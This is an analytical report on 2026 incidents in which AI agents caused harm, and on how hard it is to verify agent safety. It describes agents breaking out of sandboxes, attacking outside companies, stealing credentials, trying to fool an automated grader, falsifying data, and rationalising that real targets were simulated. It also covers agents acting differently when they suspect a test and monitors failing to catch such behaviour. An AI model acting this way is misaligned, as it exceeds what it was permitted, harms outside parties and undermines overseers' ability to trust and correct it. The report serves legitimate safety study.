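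The open connection explains how the agents could reach outsiders, but not why some did. Most of AISI's runs went as intended even though the connection was open. Models also differ when they face the same choice, which suggests that the set-up is not the whole explanation. In one test, Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package and looked only at the next step. Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 always did. However, Opus 5 almost never held back when the researchers replayed the research model's decision to attack its neighbours.

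The false statement about internet access is a better excuse, and it probably explains part of what happened in Anthropic's tests. It can't explain what happened in AISI's tests, because those agents had internet access for downloading tools, and Mythos 5 still decided that the people it met online were probably not real. AISI cautions that it can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions had real effects.

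A third possibility is that the behaviour depends on the instruction to attack, in which case we can learn little from it about ordinary work. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked the model for a cyberattack. The scenarios with ordinary software work are some evidence against this, because Mythos 5 tried to get out of its sandbox in 59% of them. But those tasks were designed to be impossible, so they show what an agent may do when it is stuck, not how often it gets stuck. The accidental deletions that users have reported were also nothing like the long campaign against the open-source project.

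Anthropic's July review found that six of 141,006 runs had led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one in 12. Anthropic's total includes every run in which the model might have been able to get online, whereas AISI had given all its agents a connection. Both figures come from hacking exercises, which are a tiny share of what people use agents for, so they don't establish how common such behavior is in general.

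The best explanation is that containment and alignment both failed and that, at least in the worst cases, the harm required both failures. Mythos 5's package would not have reached the real PyPI if the network had been sealed or if the model had taken its own first objection seriously. Opus 4.7's case is less clear. If alignment means trying to do what the user wants, an agent that sincerely thought the company had agreed to take part was mistaken and careless, but perhaps not misaligned. Mythos 5's case is worse because better evidence did not change its behaviour.

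AISI and Anthropic have both moved towards this view. Anthropic has admitted that its models were misaligned, and AISI has admitted that its choices helped make the behaviour possible. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic also called the model's behaviour in AISI's test severe. These admissions are more credible than accusations would be, because a developer has an obvious motive to blame the test, and a tester to blame the model.

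Independent confirmation is still missing. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. AISI also planned a review by METR. As of early December, METR did not appear to have published findings from either. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on that August report, not on an investigation of the incidents. For now, outsiders can examine only Mythos 5's attack through PyPI in detail, because Anthropic has released the transcript.

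## Could side effects become catastrophic?

To date, accidents in ordinary use have been far from catastrophic. In the most serious ones, users lost their files or a small company could not operate for a weekend. Writers on AI risk often reserve the word "catastrophe" for harm to whole societies, but a California law passed in 2025 sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single AI incident.

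Ordinary software has already caused large losses by accident. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the update cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion in direct losses.

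### What could multiply a mistake

One agent's mistake could do that much damage only if something multiplied it. There are four main ways this could happen:

- *Access.* The agent can change a system that many people depend on, such as a cloud provider or a payment network.
- *Speed.* The damage is done before anyone can notice it and step in.
- *Copies.* Many agents share a fault and meet whatever triggers it at about the same time.
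- *Chains.* Agents act on what other agents have done, so one mistake leads to more.

A catastrophe doesn't require all four factors. CrowdStrike's update involved no chain of decisions, but it ran with deep access on millions of machines, and the company took 78 minutes to withdraw it.

Using many copies of the same agent can make the worst day much worse, because the copies can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance of making a certain mistake on any given day. If the mistakes are independent, there will be about 100 a day and hardly ever more than 130. If all the agents instead make the mistake in response to something that turns up one day in 100, the average will be the same, but there will be 10,000 mistakes on that day and none on the other 99.

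Identical input can be enough to make copies of an agent act alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents sent requests to two services. The group could complete eight jobs, but only if at least six requests went to one service and at least two to the other. Groups wasted less capacity when each agent received a different number as part of its input than when all nine received the same one.

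For chains, what matters is how many further mistakes each mistake causes on average. If that number is $R$ and is below 1, the expected total is

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

If each mistake causes an average of $R$ further mistakes, one initial mistake leads to an average total of two when $R$ is 0.5 and ten when $R$ is 0.9. When $R$ is above 1, mistakes can keep multiplying, as copies of the Morris worm did, until someone intervenes or there is nothing left to affect.

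### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow studied how small faults become disasters. One of his main examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a control room light suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the water cooling the reactor.

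Perrow blamed such accidents on two properties of the system. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, so there is little time to correct anything. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff have time to fix a timetable error. A dam is tightly coupled, but its operators can understand how it works. Perrow argued that serious accidents are "normal" in systems with both properties, meaning unavoidable, even if rare. He also warned that extra safety devices can make a system more complex.

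Agents tend to increase both. Nobody plans their steps in advance, and a credential in a settings file can connect two systems that their designers thought were separate. Running agents without approval prompts also removes the pauses in which a person might catch a mistake.

Perrow's theory is better at explaining accidents than at predicting them, because he offered no precise way to measure complexity or coupling. Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, found that aircraft carriers and air traffic control had very good safety records despite being complex and tightly coupled. They credited constant training and a culture in which even junior staff could stop an operation.

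### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares until a software error nearly bankrupted it in 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in a 2013 order against the company.

Knight's new trading code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. Power Peg could also no longer detect when it had filled an order, because of a change that Knight made in 2005 and didn't test.

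| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | A technician installs the new code on seven of eight servers and misses the eighth. |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system begins sending staff emails that mention a Power Peg error. It sends 97 before trading starts, but nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. The eighth server runs Power Peg and keeps sending orders that it has already filled. |
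| During the next 45 minutes | Staff try to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which makes those servers run Power Peg too. |
| About 10:15 a.m. | The trading stops. |

While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders and traded 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. If the losses built up evenly, stopping the system after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million, and letting it run 53 minutes longer than it did would have pushed them past $1 billion. Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days, and a rival took it over the following year.

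Much of this fits Perrow's account. The missed server was a simple error, but it did damage only because it interacted unexpectedly with code that nobody had used for nine years. The staff then made things worse because they didn't understand the system they were repairing. The software had no values. Each of its orders was valid, so the exchanges accepted them.

However, Knight and its shareholders bore most of the loss. The errors moved the prices of dozens of stocks, but they did not bring down other firms, and the market kept working.

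### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The clearest case of agents building on one another's actions happened during tests at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI gave hacking exercises to tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox. The people who designed the exercises estimated that 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to break into in the way the instructions required.

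*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an incident investigated by staff of METR and Redwood Research. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked other agents for ideas through a storage system they shared. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

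The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without solving their tasks, but they thought an automated grader would read their records and reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to find out how the scoring worked and how to fool it. They attacked another company, Hugging Face, mainly because they hoped to find clues there. The attack therefore resulted partly from a factual mistake, though the agents were also trying to cheat.

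On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and the next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 agents joined in total. Of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring system, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping the group. The investigators got these figures from AI agents and did not check them in detail.

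Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few held back:

- One agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part.
- Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but it kept using stolen credentials.
- A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, which it considered social engineering. It was apparently the same agent that had found the credentials.

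None of them tried to alert a person. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered it. Some of these thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. One agent's refusal did not stop the other 700.

Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the attack involved about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, about five a minute. OpenAI took at least a week from the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible.

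The agents were also persistent as a group. They had used an earlier message board, which OpenAI's staff accidentally wiped while dealing with a server outage. Axios reports that the agents were communicating again within two days.

The known damage was small compared with what that access might have allowed. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications. OpenAI later said the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

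The investigation had important limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model involved. There was so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is the most important question for catastrophic risk. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators personally regards the incident as "a major warning shot".

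On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and calls it a public nuisance. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and the state seeks $2,500 for each violation of its unfair competition law. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly.

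*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state's claims are still only allegations, and OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. But if the court agrees with California, it may not help OpenAI that nobody there intended the attack.

### Are groups of agents less safe than single agents?

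Developers increasingly build teams of agents that are meant to work together, unlike the agents at OpenAI. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams could behave less ethically than a single agent running on the same model. Two later studies looked at why groups behave worse.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treatment cost $4,000 while discharge cost $500. Treating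 only 27 patients, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would bring the average to $1,445, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, wrote programs that caught a share of the sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did, missing about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and 5 points or less for two other models. But in a second task, which involved recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. It is therefore hard to predict from a model's results on one task how a team of its copies will behave on another.

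Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program, so they were less likely to test it as a whole, notice the missed patients or try to fix the problem. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though they explained the news results less well. Letting the agents chat or review each other's work did not reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of safety and giving the whole team a written safety specification worked better. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

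Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people and share something scarce. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared one agent serving everybody with a group in which each user had their own agent. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, where the agents in a group could communicate:

| Setting | Measure | One agent for everybody | One agent per user |
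|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers waiting to merge code before a deadline | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients at a fully booked clinic | Patient booked in time and the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The shared agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the groups of agents did. Within the groups, other agents almost always sent the request to the agent that made the final booking, but in a third to a half of cases that agent booked before the message arrived.

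Many of the groups in the computing setting failed by doing too little. As groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Some GPT and Qwen agents did too much, repeatedly stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent. Clear instructions helped a lot in the clinic, where they raised Opus 5's groups to 95%, above the single shared agent. But Paliskara and colleagues point out that nobody may be able to give such instructions when strangers' agents share a system.

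The two studies weaken a common reassurance that a model which behaves well alone will also behave well in a group, though neither involved a cascade or anything close to a catastrophe.

### The case for ordinary safety engineering

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can control AI with the kinds of methods they use for other technologies. Their examples include monitoring, least privilege, fail-safes that put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit. They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, an agent that badly misreads its instructions would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with an important one.

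Knight's losses support the first part of this argument. A circuit breaker set at $10 million would have stopped the trading after about a minute. The SEC already required firms like Knight to have controls against such errors, and fined the company $12 million because its controls were inadequate. Hugging Face is another example. According to the public broadcaster KQED, its staff noticed the break-in and stopped it without outside help, and OpenAI realised only days later that its own tests were the source.

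But in both cases, organisations also failed to use methods they knew about. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that OpenAI had deliberately disabled its monitoring systems during the tests. Success at small jobs is also a weak safeguard against rare failures, because an agent can complete hundreds of jobs before it meets a situation it handles badly.

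Agents have so far had modest goals, which is a further reason for optimism. Anthropic found that in the four incidents it investigated, its models pursued nothing beyond the assigned task, even when they attacked outsiders. OpenAI's agents also kept to the goal of passing their tests. An agent whose only goal is to finish a task has no reason to keep causing harm once the task is over.

Anderson expects this to change as agents improve. He argues that agents with ambitious goals are the most likely to need help and therefore to recruit others, and that the groups that survive attempts to remove them will be the most persistent. He admits that the evidence from OpenAI's incident is mixed. The argument seems plausible but speculative, and it concerns agents' goals more than their mistakes.

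Catastrophes usually require harm that continues, and a single slip ends quickly. An agent that deletes the wrong database by mistake doesn't then try to stop anyone from restoring it. Total damage is roughly the rate of damage multiplied by the time until someone stops it, so to become catastrophic, a slip has to either do damage extremely fast or be hard to notice.

This is a strong point, but the effects of a slip can last much longer than the slip. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand, which took days. Recovery could be similarly slow if an agent's mistake disabled the tools people needed to fix it. Overreach is also more persistent than a slip, because an agent that keeps looking for ways around obstacles may undo people's first attempts to stop it.

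### Which conditions hold now?

Speed is the condition that agents most clearly meet. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and an approval process that starts after the damage can't prevent such a loss. Detecting a problem can take even longer than responding to it, as it did at OpenAI.

A few companies' models run a large share of all agents, so the same fault could affect many of them. However, no published incident has involved thousands of separately owned agents doing the same damage at the same time. Differences between users' tasks and permissions probably help prevent this, but a faulty update to a popular agent would remove some of that protection.

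Chains of side effects have occurred inside OpenAI, where many agents ran at once and shared a system. They are probably less common elsewhere, since most Codex users outside the company run only one agent at a time. They will become more likely as more people run teams of agents or let agents share codebases and calendars.

Access to critical systems is the condition for catastrophe that agents meet least. They have reached small companies' live databases and Hugging Face's internal systems, but none of the published cases involved an agent in control of a power grid, a payment network or hospital equipment. However, agents also write software for other organisations, so a mistake could reach such systems indirectly if nobody caught it in testing.

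A billion-dollar accident seems possible today, most likely through a mistake in software that millions of machines install automatically. An accident that killed large numbers of people would probably require an agent to disrupt physical systems for longer than backups and manual controls could compensate. No recorded incident has come close to that, but the main protection is that operators have not yet given agents the necessary access to such systems, and they could grant it much faster than anyone could make the agents reliable.

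## Can a developer show that an agent is safe before giving it access?

A developer can show this for some kinds of access. A few thousand trials without a mistake would be decent evidence that an agent can safely sort files in a folder with a nightly backup, where the worst mistake would waste an afternoon. For access to a payment network, where one mistake in a million might be too many, nobody has published anywhere near enough evidence, and testing alone probably can't provide it.

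Verification here means having evidence strong enough to put an upper limit on how often a system will cause harm under the conditions in which people will use it. The evidence can fall short of certainty, but it must show more than a good test score does. The developer has to state the limit as a number and say which conditions it applies to.

### Four kinds of evidence

Nearly all the published evidence about agents comes from behavioural tests, in which researchers give an agent tasks and count how often it does harm.

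Researchers can also inspect the model's internals. Its developer can record every calculation it makes, but the records are hard to interpret. If people could read them reliably, they could look for a tendency to do harm before any harm happens. Current tools are far from reliable. Anthropic asked the research model from its hacking incidents whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers the model indicated that it would not, but in 210 of those it carried on, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into sentences found a stable sign of rationalisation in only 10 of the 210. It found none in the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, so it raised few false alarms, but it may have missed most of the rationalisation.

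A mathematical proof can show that a program has a certain property for every possible input. Proof works well for some of the tools agents use, but not for the agents themselves.

Finally, a developer can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a format that nuclear and railway engineers have used for decades. AISI describes it as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. For the folder agent, the developer might argue that it rarely deletes the wrong file, that it can't reach anything outside the folder, and that somebody has checked that the backup restores properly, and would need separate evidence for each claim.

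AISI has also published a template for the simplest kind of safety case, which argues that a model can't do a particular harmful thing, such as hacking. That argument doesn't work for most side effects, because an agent that can delete files can delete the wrong one.

### What clean runs can show

Suppose an agent completes $n$ test runs without doing any harm. If each run independently has a probability $p$ of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm at all is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

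$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the true rate may well be lower than 3 in 1,000, but the test can't rule out a rate that high.

| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible | Harmful runs per day at that rate, in a million runs |
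|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 54,218 | 1 in 18,000 | 55 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 |

The third row is a real case, in which OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its monitor flagged nothing at severity 4, the highest grade. The true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000, assuming the monitor would have caught every case. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to one in 9,000. OpenAI has little evidence from real behaviour about how many it catches, because severity 4 has only ever come up in false alarms and in artificial examples made to check the monitor.

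Small tests can miss rare failures. Apollo Research gave both of OpenAI's models a simulated research task, in which GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. If Apollo had also run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels. AISI's hacking tests were even smaller. Sol went out of scope in one of its 35 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about one in 1,400 to one in seven.

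Three million runs are practical if each takes a minute, but the runs in which Claude models attacked real companies lasted at least ten hours. Three million runs of that length would take more than 3,400 years in total, or about four months with 10,000 agents working at once, and by then the developer may have released another model. If a single run fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the developer would need 4.7 million runs to show the same rate.

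The developer can't fix that failure and rerun the same tests, either, because the fix may work only on those tests. A fair count has to start again with new ones. It therefore helps that OpenAI built two of its tests, one on warnings and one on refusals by an automatic reviewer, after Astra had finished training.

### Why test runs differ from real use

The rule of three assumes that the test runs are a random sample of the situations the agent will meet. Such a sample is much harder to get than a large number of runs.

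One difficulty is that people connect new tools and hand over longer jobs as they come to trust an agent, so a sample of past tasks may contain nothing like future ones. OpenAI's replays are among the most realistic tests available, but they also use past tasks. The new model takes only the final turn in each replay, so the replays can't reveal errors that would result from its own earlier decisions.

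Testing can also miss failures that occur only when several uncommon conditions coincide. Suppose a loss occurs only when the folder is shared, the backup has failed, two files have similar names, the request is vague and the user is away. If each condition holds in one task in ten, independently of the others, all five coincide in one task in 100,000. A random sample of 54,218 tasks would have a 58% chance of containing no such case. Testers can deliberately set up only the combinations they think of.

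Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In the real sessions from which OpenAI built its replays, the models' reasoning showed this suspicion 0.76% of the time. In the replays, Astra's reasoning showed it 9.6% of the time, though some of this difference may be due to Astra, since the real sessions came from a mixture of models. In Apollo's tests, which were more artificial, the figure reached 50.6% when Astra reasoned for longest. Apollo, which had only three days, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

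If an agent never does harm in a test it recognises, only the runs it fails to recognise count as evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Apollo also ran 20,000 versions of its research task in which the prompt explained the harm that false data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. If Astra recognised none of these runs as tests, the upper bound on its rate of falsification is 1.5 in 10,000. If it recognised half of them, the bound is 3 in 10,000, and if it recognised nearly all of them, the result is very little evidence about ordinary use.

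A test can also exaggerate the danger, because a model that thinks nothing is real may be careless in the test but careful with a real customer. OpenAI acknowledges that the error can go either way. So a tester who finds signs that the model suspected a test can't correct the result by adding a margin, because it isn't clear whether the test overstated or understated the danger.

### The audit that missed Mythos 5

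Anthropic audits every model before release, partly with an automated auditor that puts the model into simulated situations and tries to draw out bad behaviour. The audit of Mythos 5 did not show how far the model would go when a hacking exercise left it connected to the real internet. Anthropic had trained two versions and released the one that did slightly worse in the alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation it had seen between earlier training runs.

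Anthropic had never tested the right combination, which was a hacking exercise with mixed signs of being real and simulated and no solution within its scope. It is now adding impossible tasks, runs of thousands of turns, and settings with several agents to its tests.

There had been milder signs. In an earlier business simulation, a related model, Fable 5, called price-fixing unethical and then reasoned its way into doing it. The predecessor, Mythos Preview, had searched a computer's running programs for users' credentials. Testing had therefore found this type of behaviour but not how severe it could become, which matters most when deciding how much access to give.

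Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview before using the model more widely as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only after this review, in monitored internal use. It concludes that tests before release are still necessary, but that control should depend more on releasing a model in stages and monitoring it.

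Anthropic's later simulations of a hacking exercise are hard to interpret too. Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in 33% of its 150 runs, against 82% for Mythos 5. Chance could shift the 33% by about seven or eight points, but the test's design causes bigger problems. The auditor adapts to each model, so the models did not face identical tests. It also plays the people in the exercise, and its messages can seem machine-written, which gives a model good reason to conclude that the exercise is fake. The 33% might therefore measure how often Mythos 5.1 would attack real people or how often the simulation failed to convince it, and Anthropic can't yet separate the two.

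In another simulation, Anthropic recreated a simple version of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of its eight production models carried it out. Anthropic also ran a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to cheat, and that version attacked in 38% of runs. This shows that the test can detect a model at least that willing to attack, which makes the production models' results more informative than if no model had attacked. However, Mythos 5 was among the models that passed, despite having done the most harm in the other exercise.

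Anthropic calls the problem of building tests that reliably reveal every failure before release unsolved.

### Does GPT-6 Astra stay within scope?

A test of OpenAI's newer model illustrates how far a perfect score can be trusted. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and planted a second copy of the secret text in nearby systems that the agent had no permission to attack. Because the assigned problems were nearly impossible, an agent aiming only to get the text would have reason to go after the copy.

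OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and that Astra did so in 0%. The system card gives higher figures for Sol at maximum reasoning effort, 55.4% in the original test and 59.6% in a slightly updated one, but Astra scores zero in every version.

This difference is too large to be luck. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to imitate this test, although its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general. If that is true, Astra applied something it had learned elsewhere to an unfamiliar situation, as a developer would hope.

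Astra's observed rate was zero, but its true rate in this test could be higher. OpenAI reports that Sol honestly solved the assigned problem in 0.3% of the updated runs, which suggests about 300 runs or more. If Astra had 300 runs, its true rate could be as high as 1%. The test also covers only two kinds of planted system, both inside a hacking exercise. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a note to the card saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh that absence against the remaining failures, the signs of test awareness and the limits of monitoring.

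The results for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, support that caution. It also scored zero on the planted systems, but anyone who saw only that score would have overestimated how safely it would act in a different test. In that test, agents doing a browsing task could find a message board with instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-6 Sol followed the instructions in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, while Astra never followed them.

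AISI's results for Astra are less favourable. AISI simulated difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed accidental. According to OpenAI's card, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet. In some runs, it invented identities to get malicious code accepted into a simulated open-source project. Attacks outside the exercise fell to 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, gives a much higher figure than the card, presumably for a different set of simulations.

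AISI also found that Astra did this more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the reverse of OpenAI's ranking. One test placed something worth taking inside its own infrastructure, while the other left open a way to reach outsiders. A model can learn to resist one but not the other, so the two results conflict less than they appear to.

In AISI's test, Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has good reason to think it is in a simulation, the 12% is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real situations. But ignorance of the limits doesn't explain the attacks, since Astra's reasoning mentioned scope in every run in a subset that AISI examined. It also often tried to ask for permission, and in some cases went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

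The two versions of AISI's instructions also show how much a safety claim can depend on a sentence in the prompt. A developer who ran 100 tests, all with the explicit version, would have had a 67% chance of seeing no attacks, and its customers might then write prompts like the other version.

### What proof can cover

A proof avoids the problem of sampling. The engineer writes a property in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step of the proof follows from the one before. If the proof is correct, the property holds for all the inputs it covers, including ones nobody would think to test.

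Machine-checked proofs about software have traditionally taken experts years of work. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Nobody has to trust the author of a proof, whether a person or an AI model, because the checker would reject a faulty proof.

A proof can be narrow. For example, an engineer might prove that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size, but the program could still have other faults.

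Nobody can give such a proof for an agent's judgement, partly because of the model's size and partly because a proof needs an exact statement of what it is to prove. The rule "never delete a file that somebody still needs" cannot be stated exactly. Whether anyone needs the file "budget" depends on a colleague's script and on what the colleague plans to do on Friday, neither of which is part of the program.

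An engineer could prove limits on the tool rather than the agent, for example that a deletion tool always keeps a recoverable copy for 30 days, or that a payment tool never sends more than $100 a day in total. These guarantees would hold whatever the agent asked for, regardless of its alignment or whether it recognises a test. This is probably the best current use of proof for agents.

Such a guarantee covers only the exact statement that was proved. Suppose Craig's agent had used a tool that provably deleted nothing outside the "mirror" folder. If the proof had defined "outside" by the file's path and hadn't accounted for junctions, it would have been valid, and the tool would still have deleted the 48,218 files. A proof about a sandbox program doesn't help if someone leaves the network connection open in the settings, as happened in Anthropic's exercises. A verified email tool will still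 send a message to the wrong customer if the agent enters the wrong address.

### Combining evidence

A safety case can support a much lower rate of harm than tests of the agent alone. Suppose a file is permanently lost only if the agent deletes it by mistake, the tool fails to keep a copy, and the nightly backup has failed as well. If the first happens in at most one task in 1,000 and each of the others at most one time in 100, and they are independent, the chance of a permanent loss is

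$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

By the rule of three, showing this directly would take 30 million runs without a failure, while supporting the three parts separately would take about 3,000, 300 and 300 such runs.

A safety case that relies on several protections depends on whether they fail independently. In the PocketOS case, a single call deleted both the database and the backups stored with it, so the backups added almost no protection. An agent that switches off a backup to save time would have the same effect. To make a good safety case, a developer therefore has to look for single actions that defeat several protections at once, which testing each protection on its own won't reveal.

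Developers can also widen access in stages. An agent might start with read-only access, then be allowed to make reversible changes. Its record at each stage comes from real use, which largely avoids the problem that tests may not represent real use. OpenAI now restricts new Astra-class models for an initial period before using them more widely inside the company. But a good record at one stage doesn't fully show that an agent will be safe at the next. An agent could summarize an inbox well ten thousand times and still delete the wrong messages.

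### Nobody verifies employees either

One objection is that this standard is unfair because people are not held to it. Companies give new accountants access to their bank accounts without three million clean trials, even though applicants know they are being assessed in a job interview.

The objection is right that employers don't demand proof. They rely on other protections, some of which apply to agents better than others.

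Someone who handles 20 tasks a day would need about 600 years to complete three million, so nobody has verified an accountant statistically. Employers do have long experience of how people in general behave, though, and an accountant's record of ten careful years still applies because the accountant is the same person. A widely used agent could build up more evidence than any employee within days, because all its copies contribute to its record. But that record covers only one version, and OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in about two months.

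In many legal systems, an employer has to pay for harm that an employee does at work. A company that deploys an agent may be liable in a similar way, though courts have settled little of this so far. But an agent has no personal stake, whereas an accountant knows beforehand that ignoring the rules can mean losing a job, a licence or their freedom.

An employee is a safer choice than an agent partly because people work more slowly. A person who starts deleting the wrong files gets through a few before a colleague notices, while Craig's agent deleted more than 500 files a second.

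The number of copies of an agent may matter most. A hundred copies may all misread the same instruction, whereas 100 accountants would make different mistakes and some would notice the mistakes of others. In Anthropic's exercises, four runs of Opus 4.7 made the same mistake about the same real company. Four people might have done so too, but at least one of them would probably have asked.

Employers also don't trust people as much as the objection implies. A new bookkeeper may prepare a payment but need a second signature to send it, and airline pilots take simulator checks throughout their careers. Where one person could do great damage, organisations ask for more evidence or give that person less power. Treating agents like employees would mean applying the same rule to them, with stricter limits where their speed and numbers make a mistake harder to contain.

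## How much do limits on access reduce the harm?

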